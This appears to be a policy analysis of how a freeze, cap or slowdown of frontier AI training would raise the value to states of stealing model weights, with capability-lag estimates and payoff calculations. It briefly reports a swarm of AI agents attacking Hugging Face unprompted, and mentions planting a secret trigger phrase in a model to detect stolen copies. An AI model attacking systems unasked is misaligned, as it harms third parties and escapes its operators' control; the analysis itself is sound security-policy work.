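# How a pause in frontier AI training changes the payoff from stealing model weights

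## Model weights, weight theft and proposals to pause the frontier

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has hundreds of billions of them or more. The frontier is the capability of the best models that exist at a given time, released or not. Most companies at the frontier keep their weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Weight theft means obtaining a copy of the weights without the owner's consent.

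In 2026 a separate debate, over whether to slow or stop the training of more capable models, reached the chief executives of the leading AI companies. That debate bears on weight theft because a stolen model normally falls behind as developers build better ones, and a pause would delay this. A pause might therefore make a stolen model worth more. It might also make states more willing to try to steal one, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

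### What a copy is worth and what it leaves out

Training starts with weights that are close to random. Thousands of specialised chips run text and other data through the model for weeks or months, adjusting the weights after each batch until the model answers well. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the finished weights as in effect a single computer file, and calls access to them "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". Developing a closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks.

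By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running the finished model takes about two per weight for every token it reads or writes. Training therefore takes about as much computation as running the model over three times as many tokens. If a developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, a thief avoids computation equivalent to running the model over 45 trillion tokens and pays only for the use it wants. The true saving is larger, since the developer also paid for failed experiments, data and salaries. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI threats, quotes a definition from Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, in which weights combine computation, processed data and algorithmic improvements, each of them costly. Nevo and colleagues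 add that a thief gets full use of the model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in some cases, though not in all.

Part of the reason for caution is that a thief needs more than the file. The first requirement is chips with enough memory to hold the weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills about 1,000 gigabytes, which is the memory of thirteen H100s, the Nvidia chip that treaty drafters use as a unit of measurement. Thirteen might serve a small office, but a ministry or an industry would need far more. The thief also needs engineers who can get such a system running and some knowledge of the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in calculations. These requirements could stop a criminal gang but should not stop a state with its own AI industry. The stolen copy also comes without the training data, methods and staff needed to produce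 a successor.

A company can monitor how its customers use a model and cut them off, but it can do neither with a stolen copy running on someone else's chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version. It also says that theft by key adversaries could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The loss can be that large only if the thief starts years behind. A thief who trails by months gains only months, at least while everyone keeps training.

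### Distillation and open weights

Two other routes lead to a capable model that somebody else paid for, and news reports often run them together with theft.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which gives the new model some of the original's ability. The distiller doesn't need the original weights, only the ability to send questions and collect answers. The distiller still has to pay for a training run, though it usually costs much less than the original developer's. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats protecting weights against insiders and outsiders as a separate security problem from stopping people from extracting or replicating a model through its query interface.

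The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone can download them without stealing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, which makes them worth stealing. A thief gains only the difference in capability between the best closed model they can steal and the best open-weight model.

A rule about training affects these routes differently. Distillation is a form of training, so a cap on training can restrict it. Downloading involves no training, but it provides only models that developers have chosen to publish. A thief can get a closed-weight frontier model without training anything.

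### The public record of theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Leading AI companies had other breaches, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

The lack of recorded cases is little reassurance, because a state that had stolen weights would have every reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice the theft or might not disclose it. It also means that nobody can estimate from past cases how often states try to steal weights or how often they succeed. Claims about how a pause would change their behaviour therefore have to rest on reasoning about incentives and on analogies with other technologies.

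In a well-known case, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres, not model weights. Such secrets help their holder build and train models, whereas weights are a finished model. The difference matters more under a pause than before it, because a state that obeys a ban on frontier training has little lawful use for better ways to train but could use a finished model immediately.

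### Four kinds of restraint

People use the word "pause" for several measures that would affect a stolen model quite differently.

A freeze is an agreement under which no party trains a model beyond the existing frontier. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The treaty would hold capabilities roughly where they are, possibly for decades. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban of that kind applies only above a certain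 level of capability, so developers could keep training more capable models until they reached it.

A freeze leaves existing models running. As Rodriguez explains for a general audience in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today.

A training cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers can keep increasing training computation until they reach a cap set above the frontier, whereas a cap below the frontier works almost like a freeze. Even then, better methods can produce more capable models with the same computation. MIRI's draft sets its cap below the frontier and restricts research to prevent such gains.

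Pacing slows progress without stopping it. The best-known version comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training, and he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

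An open letter, also called "Pacing the Frontier", asks the government only to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an analysis by Fist and Khan for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees across every US frontier company signed the letter. Fist and Khan read it as an argument for building the option to slow down.

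In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation for his plan and repeated that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. No one could use a much more capable new model to advance the next one for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computation, though he proposes no values for them. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass the thresholds without matching gains in safety. Anthropic has meanwhile imposed a 14-day wait on itself, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports, and has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

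Critics have called all this too weak. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds even the best practice that Anthropic holds up as an example to its rivals "woefully inadequate". The length of the delay is what matters to a thief. If one developer postpones its next model by six weeks, a stolen copy of its current one stays at the frontier for at most about six weeks longer, and for less if a rival releases a better model first. A treaty lasting decades could keep the copy there much longer.

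Amodei wants pacing to be combined with limits on chip exports to China, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The stated reason is that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States. This is close to the argument that a pause keeps a stolen model useful for longer, but it concerns which country leads and would apply even if stolen models became outdated as quickly as they do without a pause.

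Delayed release, in which a developer trains a model and then withholds it, is the mildest measure. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, suggested something like this in response to Amodei. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account and not a strong source, says that Anthropic has put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. Because training continues, delayed release does not keep an older stolen model at the frontier. But it does create models that no customer can buy, and a thief who stole one would have something not openly available.

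Governments have not taken up the call. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying China would catch up, and Beijing dismissed the companies' appeals as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but neither limits training. According to Punto Informatico, a US law may have better prospects in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. At the start of December 2026, pacing was the policy of individual companies, while a freeze or a treaty cap had only been proposed.

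### The rules of the MIRI draft

In their paper, Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition led by the United States and China that would bind its members to the following limits. They describe the figures as best guesses, and a technical body could adjust them.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
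| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Holding a cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research that would advance general AI substantially, make training much cheaper or defeat verification | Restricted |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

Developers had already trained models with more compute than the cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. A state that had no such model when the treaty took effect could not lawfully train one at that scale without a special exemption. The exemptions Scher and colleagues have in mind are for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

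The agreement sets a stricter limit on post-training, the further training of an existing model, because so many strong models are already in circulation. This limit covers any training of a model that predates the agreement, including fine-tuning, so it would also apply to a stolen model. The research rules cover algorithms, the design and fabrication of more efficient AI chips, and methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. They do not cover work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, that does not advance general capability.

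Scher and colleagues set the monitoring threshold at 16 H100s mainly with training in mind. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so small unmonitored clusters pose little danger of illegal training. Running a model takes much less compute. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which by the arithmetic above is enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A thief could run a very large stolen model, slowly and for a few users, on hardware too small to be monitored.

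The agreement would have no end date. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but would have to give up its larger chip clusters or make them inoperable.

The last rule in the table matters most for theft. Scher and colleagues allow existing models to keep running because people have legitimate uses for them and because nobody can recall weights that are already public. They also bar any party from gaining access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. Whoever has the best closed models when the agreement is signed can therefore keep using them without having to share them. Scher and colleagues were considering the models of August 2025, which did not seem to them clearly capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They concede that an agreement reached later, after AI had become more dangerous, would need to control the use of models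 as well as training. The weights that existed by then would also be more valuable to steal.

A halt has one clear security advantage, because thieves can't steal models that haven't been trained. The argument below concerns models that already exist.

### The argument in premises

According to *Certified Safe*, whoever obtains a copy of a model's weights, and has suitable chips, can use the model for a small part of what it cost to develop. While training continues, a stolen model loses value because its owner and others build better ones (obsolescence), and because the thief could by then have built or downloaded an equal one (catch-up). A freeze stops most obsolescence, because nobody may train the better model. It also slows catch-up, because a thief bound by the same rules may not train an equal model either, and can download one only if somebody publishes it. The MIRI draft agreement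 allows existing frontier models to stay in use, so their weights can still be copied. A successful theft is therefore worth more under a freeze, and its value rises with how long the thief expects the freeze to last. If the chance of success, the cost of the attempt and the expected penalty stay the same, the incentive to steal rises too. These conclusions about payoff and incentive are inferences.

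## How stolen weights lose or gain value while the frontier moves

The argument starts from the claim that a stolen model loses value while everyone keeps training. This is true for most of the ways a state might use the model, but less true for two very important ones: a single catastrophic attack and research on the next generation of AI. How quickly the model loses value also depends on whether the cause is obsolescence or catch-up.

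### Two different losses

Obsolescence depends on the best model in the world, while catch-up depends on what the thief could have had without stealing. Either can happen with little of the other, and scores from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, include examples of both cases. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

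Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the top of the index on 9 June 2026 with a score of 162.5, and no model in Epoch's data of 1 September had passed it. Suppose a Chinese agency had stolen it on the day it came out. China's best model at the time, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.6, so the stolen model would have been about nine points ahead. Five weeks later the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. That would have cut the stolen model's lead by about two fifths, to about five points, even though Fable 5 still had the highest score.

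Something similar happened more slowly in 2023. GPT-4 came out in March with a score of 126.2, and no model passed it until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Meanwhile, the best open-weight score rose from 109.7 (Meta's LLaMA-65B) to 118.0 (Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral). If someone had stolen GPT-4 at launch, its lead over free models would have halved by the end of the year.

A stolen copy of OpenAI's o3, by contrast, would have given a Chinese agency a model better than anything made in China, even after newer OpenAI models had made it obsolete. o3 scored 147.1 on its release in April 2025. GPT-5 passed it in August, and by December GPT-5.2 Pro was eight points above it. But when Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models on data up to that December, no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3. On Epoch's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the first to do so, in January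 2026, nine months after o3 came out.

These scores have wide error margins. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### How fast the frontier and its followers move

Epoch's index is also the source of the most useful figures on speed.

| Measure | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the frontier | 14 points a year | September 2024 to June 2026 |
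| Time a model stays at the top | Median of about seven weeks | Since February 2024 |
| Lag of Chinese models behind American ones | Seven months on average, from four to 14 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones | Four months on average | January to May 2026 |

Epoch AI estimated the growth rate by fitting a straight line through the 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) that were the best available when they came out. A line that begins in April 2024 instead gives about 15 points a year. Epoch's line for earlier models rises by only six points a year, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. A stolen model now falls behind the frontier roughly twice as fast as it would have when GPT-4 was new.

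The figure for time at the top comes from the Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 led for about a year, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run. The top spot also changed in November 2026 on a separate index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

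The seven-week figure makes obsolescence look worse than it is. A ministry using a stolen model would hardly notice that it had dropped to second place. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about two points in seven weeks, and some new leaders are barely better than the old ones. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points.

The lags matter more. To measure the Chinese lag, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day and counted the time since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest gap was the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. Later estimates are close to the average gap. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research and interviews on AI risk, estimates that China's best models match American models from six and a half months earlier.

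Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points between the best closed and the best open-weight models, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes seven months to cover that gap. Epoch's four-month lag for open-weight models is shorter because its test was lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so most of the difference between the four-month and seven-month figures probably comes from the test and the period covered.

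Even six months may be too short. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to its estimate. A thief inside a company doesn't have to wait for the release, so a copy taken as soon as training ends could stay ahead of Chinese models for about nine months instead of seven.

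None of these figures shows how much a point is worth. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Nine extra points might be worth much more to a thief if they carry a model past the level some job requires than if they don't.

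### Nevo on competition and misuse

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at RAND, whether stolen weights have limited value because the next generation of models will soon surpass them. He replied that it depends on what the attacker wants. He thought the point was relevant if the worry is competition between countries over who has the most capable models, but added that theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage" compared with where it would otherwise have been.

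Going by the measured lags, stealing a frontier model would save China seven to nine months, not the years estimated in the interview. A country with no AI industry might need years to build such a model, but it can download a Chinese one. A longer estimate was easier to defend when the interview came out in August 2024, because Chinese developers had just taken 14 months to pass GPT-4. Today, theft would save years only if the thief used the stolen model to speed up its own progress.

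Nevo said that misuse concerned him most. He rejected the objection in that case because a model that can help someone "do something terrible" can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

This is a good answer to obsolescence but a weaker one to catch-up. Suppose an attacker steals a model that is good enough to help make a weapon, and six months later a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one. The attacker could then have had the same help for free, so the theft gave them only a six-month head start. In discussing Claude Mythos, which it describes as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, 80,000 Hours says that people should expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI to come from China about six months later.

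A six-month head start could be enough for a catastrophe, and developers may choose not to publish a model with abilities like these. Companies therefore have a strong reason to protect their weights whether or not there is a pause. But Nevo was describing what a defender should fear, which explains much less about why a state's interest in stealing weights would rise or fall with the pace of training. The payoff argument is about what a thief wants, and the states most able to steal weights would have little use for a one-off catastrophe that might reach their own people.

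### How different uses age

Selling access to a stolen model is probably the worst use of it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Even if the thief had taken an unreleased model, the developer could release its own best one and undercut the thief. A public service would also risk exposing the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase and try the phrase on any service it suspects. Customers can also leave for a better model within weeks, so obsolescence reduces a stolen model's value most when the thief is selling access.

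He also doubts that a thief would make much by selling the weights to another government. Some governments might pay $100 million or more, but one that can download an open-weight model a couple of months behind the frontier has little reason to. A thief might do better by quietly supplying the model to companies in its own country. Those companies would compare it with the domestic models they can already use, and it would stay useful for roughly as long as those models took to catch up.

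In military and intelligence work, the value of a stolen model over time depends largely on whether it has to compete with an opponent's models. An agency that uses one to translate and sort intercepted messages will get the same results next year as this year. A better American model doesn't change those results, although a better domestic one would make the theft pointless. If the agency uses the copy to plan operations against an opponent who has newer models, the copy becomes a worse match with each new model the opponent releases. Armed forces are also slow to adopt new systems. If testing and integration take a year, the frontier will have moved 14 points before they put the copy into regular use.

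A stolen model becomes less useful for cyber operations as defenders fix the flaws it could exploit. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, PYMNTS reports, and OpenAI has limited the model to approved security customers. Once Mozilla fixes those flaws, no stolen model can exploit them in an updated browser. Defenders with a newer model should find flaws that the thief's copy would miss, but an equal model also leaves fewer flaws for the thief to find if defenders use it early and widely enough.

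Access gained with a stolen model can outlast the model's usefulness. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which Nevo recounts to Rodriguez and Harris, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service had undetected access to its targets for about 14 months. If a thief gained similar access in the first few weeks of using a stolen model, they would have most of the model's value before newer models surpassed it. Cyber use therefore favours a thief who acts quickly. Rapid obsolescence may matter less for the first few cyber operations than for any other use of stolen weights, but more for later operations.

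### Released and unreleased models

Banerjee mainly distinguishes between models that are already on sale and models that are not. A state that can buy access to a released model, openly or through a front company, gains less by stealing it. The theft also wouldn't teach the state much about how to build a successor, unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents. In that case, a thief might extract trade secrets by asking the model questions.

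He thinks a model that its developer uses only internally is worth more to steal if it speeds up AI research. His example is an imaginary GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way and perhaps leap ahead. Without that speedup, he thinks an unreleased model might not be worth much more than a released one.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, which lets them do more in those fields. A stolen copy without those safeguards would give a thief abilities that ordinary customers can't buy. So even a model on general sale is worth stealing, though much of that value lies in the cyber operations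 and misuse discussed above.

### When the stolen model does research

A thief can also use the stolen model to build better models, and the advantage may then compound. The thief's own models improve faster and then speed up further research. The stolen copy can fall far behind the frontier after it has helped start this process.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, relies partly on this idea. In the story, a leading American company, OpenBrain, develops a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. China steals the weights in February 2027 for its researchers to use. OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March, so the stolen model falls behind the frontier within weeks. The theft still helps China, because its researchers now have a far better assistant than they could have made themselves.

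China's leaders consider stealing the earlier Agent-1, but they suspect that they will succeed only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. So they must choose between stealing a weaker model now and waiting for a stronger one that may be harder to steal. Banerjee also raises the possibility that attackers get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if they got many. A thief with one chance has a reason to wait while the frontier is moving, but loses that reason under a freeze because no better model is coming.

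The scenario's numbers are assumptions, so they are not evidence that any of this would happen. The available evidence from 2026 points to real but smaller effects. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. The estimate concerned a model that Anthropic used internally and had not released. METR also tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic put on sale. This supports Banerjee's view that internal models are the better target for theft, although Zvi considers the internal and released models reasonably close.

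Anthropic was more cautious. It decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomy, according to the system card, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. Zvi disputes this and argues that, given METR's estimate, no one can be confident of it. Hong's test is a reason to be wary of the larger figures, because models that fall short of an employee's standard on ordinary research work still need capable people around them. A factor of 1.9 is compatible with that, since it suggests good researchers with powerful help, and a thief would have to provide the researchers.

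A rough estimate of what such a theft might be worth assumes that METR's factor compares research with AI to research without it, and that the thief's own models already speed up its work by a factor of 1.4 (an invented figure). In six months the thief would do 8.4 months' worth of unaided research with its own models and 11.4 months' worth with the stolen one (a factor of 1.9), a gain of three months. The gain is nearly ten months at METR's upper figure of three, and more than 21 at Banerjee's hypothetical factor of five. Only the last gain comes close to Nevo's "years", and it still depends on the thief using the model for six months.

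The thief probably wouldn't get the full factor. AI research needs chips for experiments as well as ideas and code, and ChinaTalk reports that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. Chips that are running the stolen model also can't run experiments. Because Chinese researchers have so few chips, a better assistant might mostly lengthen their queue of experiments.

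But the calculation leaves out the leader's own speed. If the American company does research at 1.9 times the unaided speed and the Chinese company at 1.4 times, the Chinese company falls behind by another three months of unaided research every six months. The familiar seven-month lag then no longer predicts when it will catch up. Stealing the model keeps the thief from being left behind, in addition to whatever the thief can do with the copy that day. If each new model widens the difference in speed, the next theft becomes more valuable too.

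Stolen weights are worth more during a race than during a freeze if the model greatly speeds up AI research, the thief has the chips and researchers to use it, and the leader is pulling away too fast for the thief to soon reach the same level alone. They are worth even more if both sides believe a small lead could become permanent. A thief that obeys a freeze loses this research benefit because it can't lawfully build a successor. A thief that plans to secretly break the freeze keeps the benefit, and could even take the lead while the leader is paused.

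At a factor near 1.9, and with a large shortage of chips, stealing weights today seems likely to gain China months of research. If a future model worked at a factor of five, theft during a race could gain years. A treaty that stopped training before then would prevent anyone from building that model, which would be the most valuable target.

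## What a freeze does to the payoff from one theft

The estimates below come from a simple illustrative calculation, not a published result. It counts only how much better the stolen model is than the best model the thief would otherwise have had, added up over the months in which it is better. With the speeds and lags that Epoch AI measured, a two-year freeze that binds both sides makes one theft worth nearly eight times as much. A pause that binds only the leader leaves the payoff unchanged, or raises it by about half if the thief's own progress depends on the leader's.

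### The sum in a race and in a mutual freeze

Suppose the frontier rises by g index points a month and the thief's own models trail it by L months. On the day of the theft, the stolen copy is gL points better than the thief's best model. The thief's models keep improving at the same pace as the frontier, so this advantage falls in a straight line and reaches zero after L months. The payoff is the area under that line, a triangle with height gL and base L, which is gL²/2.

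Epoch's two estimates of the frontier's growth are 14 and 15 points a year, so g is about 14.5 points a year, or 1.2 a month. Epoch also estimates that Chinese models lag the frontier by seven months on average, which gives L. The stolen copy then starts 8.5 points ahead of the thief's own models, and the payoff is about 30 point-months, where a point-month is one extra point of capability for one month.

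If the theft happens on the first day of a freeze that stops both sides for D months, the advantage stays at gL throughout the freeze, which adds a rectangle of area gLD. When training resumes, the thief's models start to close the gap, and the triangle follows as before. The total is gLD + gL²/2, or 1 + 2D/L times the payoff in a race. A six-month freeze raises the payoff from about 30 point-months to about 80, a factor of 2.7, and a 24-month freeze raises it to about 233, a factor of 7.9.

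Since g cancels out of the factor, an error in the measured pace of progress wouldn't change it. But a longer lag raises the payoff and lowers the factor, because a thief who is far behind gets many months of use from a stolen model even in a race.

A theft is worth the most on the first day of the freeze, if it takes the last model finished before training stopped. Halfway through a 24-month freeze, a theft is worth about 131 point-months, since only 12 months remain. A theft three months before the freeze is worth about 146, because the leader builds a better model before training stops.

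If both sides slow to a fraction s of the old pace, the gap still starts at gL but takes L/s months to close. The payoff is gL²/(2s), which is 1/s times the payoff in a race. Halving the pace doubles the payoff to about 59 point-months if the slowdown lasts at least 14 months. Six months at half pace multiplies the payoff by only 1.7. Slowing to a tenth of the old pace would multiply it by ten, but only if the slowdown lasted nearly six years.

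### When only the leader stops

If the leader stops training and the thief's country doesn't, the thief's own models still match the stolen one after seven months, so the payoff is 30 point-months, the same as in a race. Later thefts are worth less because the thief has already closed part of the gap. Stealing the same model three months into the leader's pause is worth about 10 point-months.

This assumes that the thief's country can keep up its pace without an advancing leader to follow, which is doubtful. ChinaTalk says Chinese developers are "drafting", like a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. These developers distil American models, use methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training data that has become cheaper. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that America's advantage in computing power alone should give it a lead of about 13 months, and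 that distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk itself estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two rival countries. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion from the leader, which closes a share δ of the capability gap each month. When the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap narrows. If research speed is constant and the gap starts at G, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a is the ratio of diffusion to research progress at the moment of the halt. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader.

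The 12 months are an input to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan chose the strength of diffusion to match them, which in the constant-speed version implies that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. The model does establish the direction of the effect, since any dependence on the leader makes catching up take longer than the original lag.

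In that version, summing the gap over the 12 months makes the theft worth about 1.5 times as much as in a race. Catching up takes twice as long, but the payoff less than doubles because diffusion closes much of the gap early on. If the same proportions hold for a seven-month lag, a pause by the leader alone raises the payoff from 30 point-months to about 44, still far below the 233 from a two-year mutual freeze.

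A leader acting alone is also unlikely to stop for long. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause.

### Counting only parity with the leader

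Some thieves may care less about having a better model than about matching their rival's. Under a parity rule, the stolen copy has value only while it matches the leader's best model and the thief's own models don't. In a race, that period lasts about seven weeks, the median time a model stays at the top of Epoch's index. If only the leader stops, it lasts seven months, until the thief's own models catch up. In a 24-month mutual freeze, it lasts 24 months plus the few weeks before somebody releases a better model.

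| Restraint | Extra capability (point-months) | Multiple of the race payoff | Time at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (race) | 30 | 1 | About 7 weeks |
| Leader alone stops for at least 7 months, thief keeps its pace | 30 | 1 | 7 months |
| Both at half pace for at least 14 months | 59 | 2 | About 14 weeks |
| Both freeze for 6 months | 80 | 2.7 | 6 months |
| Both freeze for 24 months | 233 | 7.9 | 24 months |

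The two measures give different results for a unilateral pause by the leader because the pause keeps the stolen copy from falling behind the leader's models but doesn't keep the thief's own models from catching up with the copy. The extra-capability measure compares the copy with the thief's own models, so it doesn't depend on what the leader builds after the theft. The parity rule compares the copy with the leader's models, so by that measure the thief benefits as soon as the leader stops improving them. For pauses shorter than the lag, parity lasts just as long whether or not the thief's country also pauses.

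Extra capability is the better measure where the thief's results don't depend on what an opponent has, as when an agency sorts intercepted messages or a ministry wants better software for its own industry. In a contest, parity with the opponent is the better measure. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, applies this kind of reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence: if the loser can steal the winner's weights, the winner won't be the only state with such a system for long, and winning is worth less.

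Firms that sell access to models are also in a contest. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models an AI industry in which customers care how a model compares with its rivals. Each firm's progress reduces the value of the others' models, and even a market leader loses value quickly if it stops improving. The paper calls this the Red Queen effect. A freeze would suspend it for both the original model and a stolen copy. In the paper's analysis, though, a model loses value as it falls further behind, not all at once when a better one appears, so the parity rule probably exaggerates how much value a copy loses in a race.

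Temporary parity may not decide a military contest either. In one of Gan's calculations, a follower trains secretly from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits. The follower overtakes the frozen frontier, but after the pause the leader is still first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Catching up during the pause gains the follower little if that milestone is what matters, but a lot if it can turn its temporary advantage into something permanent before the pause ends.

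### Testing the assumptions

The main, straight-line measure treats every index point as equally valuable. Suppose instead that the thief needs a model for one job, which the stolen model can do now and the thief's own models could do after k months without a freeze. The theft is then worth k months of use in a race and D + k months in a freeze lasting D months, which is 1 + D/k times as much. If the thief's own models need the full seven months to reach the required level, a 24-month freeze gives a factor of 4.4. If they need only one month, the factor is 25, because without the freeze the theft would provide just one month of use. The main measure in effect averages over all such jobs, so a thief with one job in mind could gain much more or much less.

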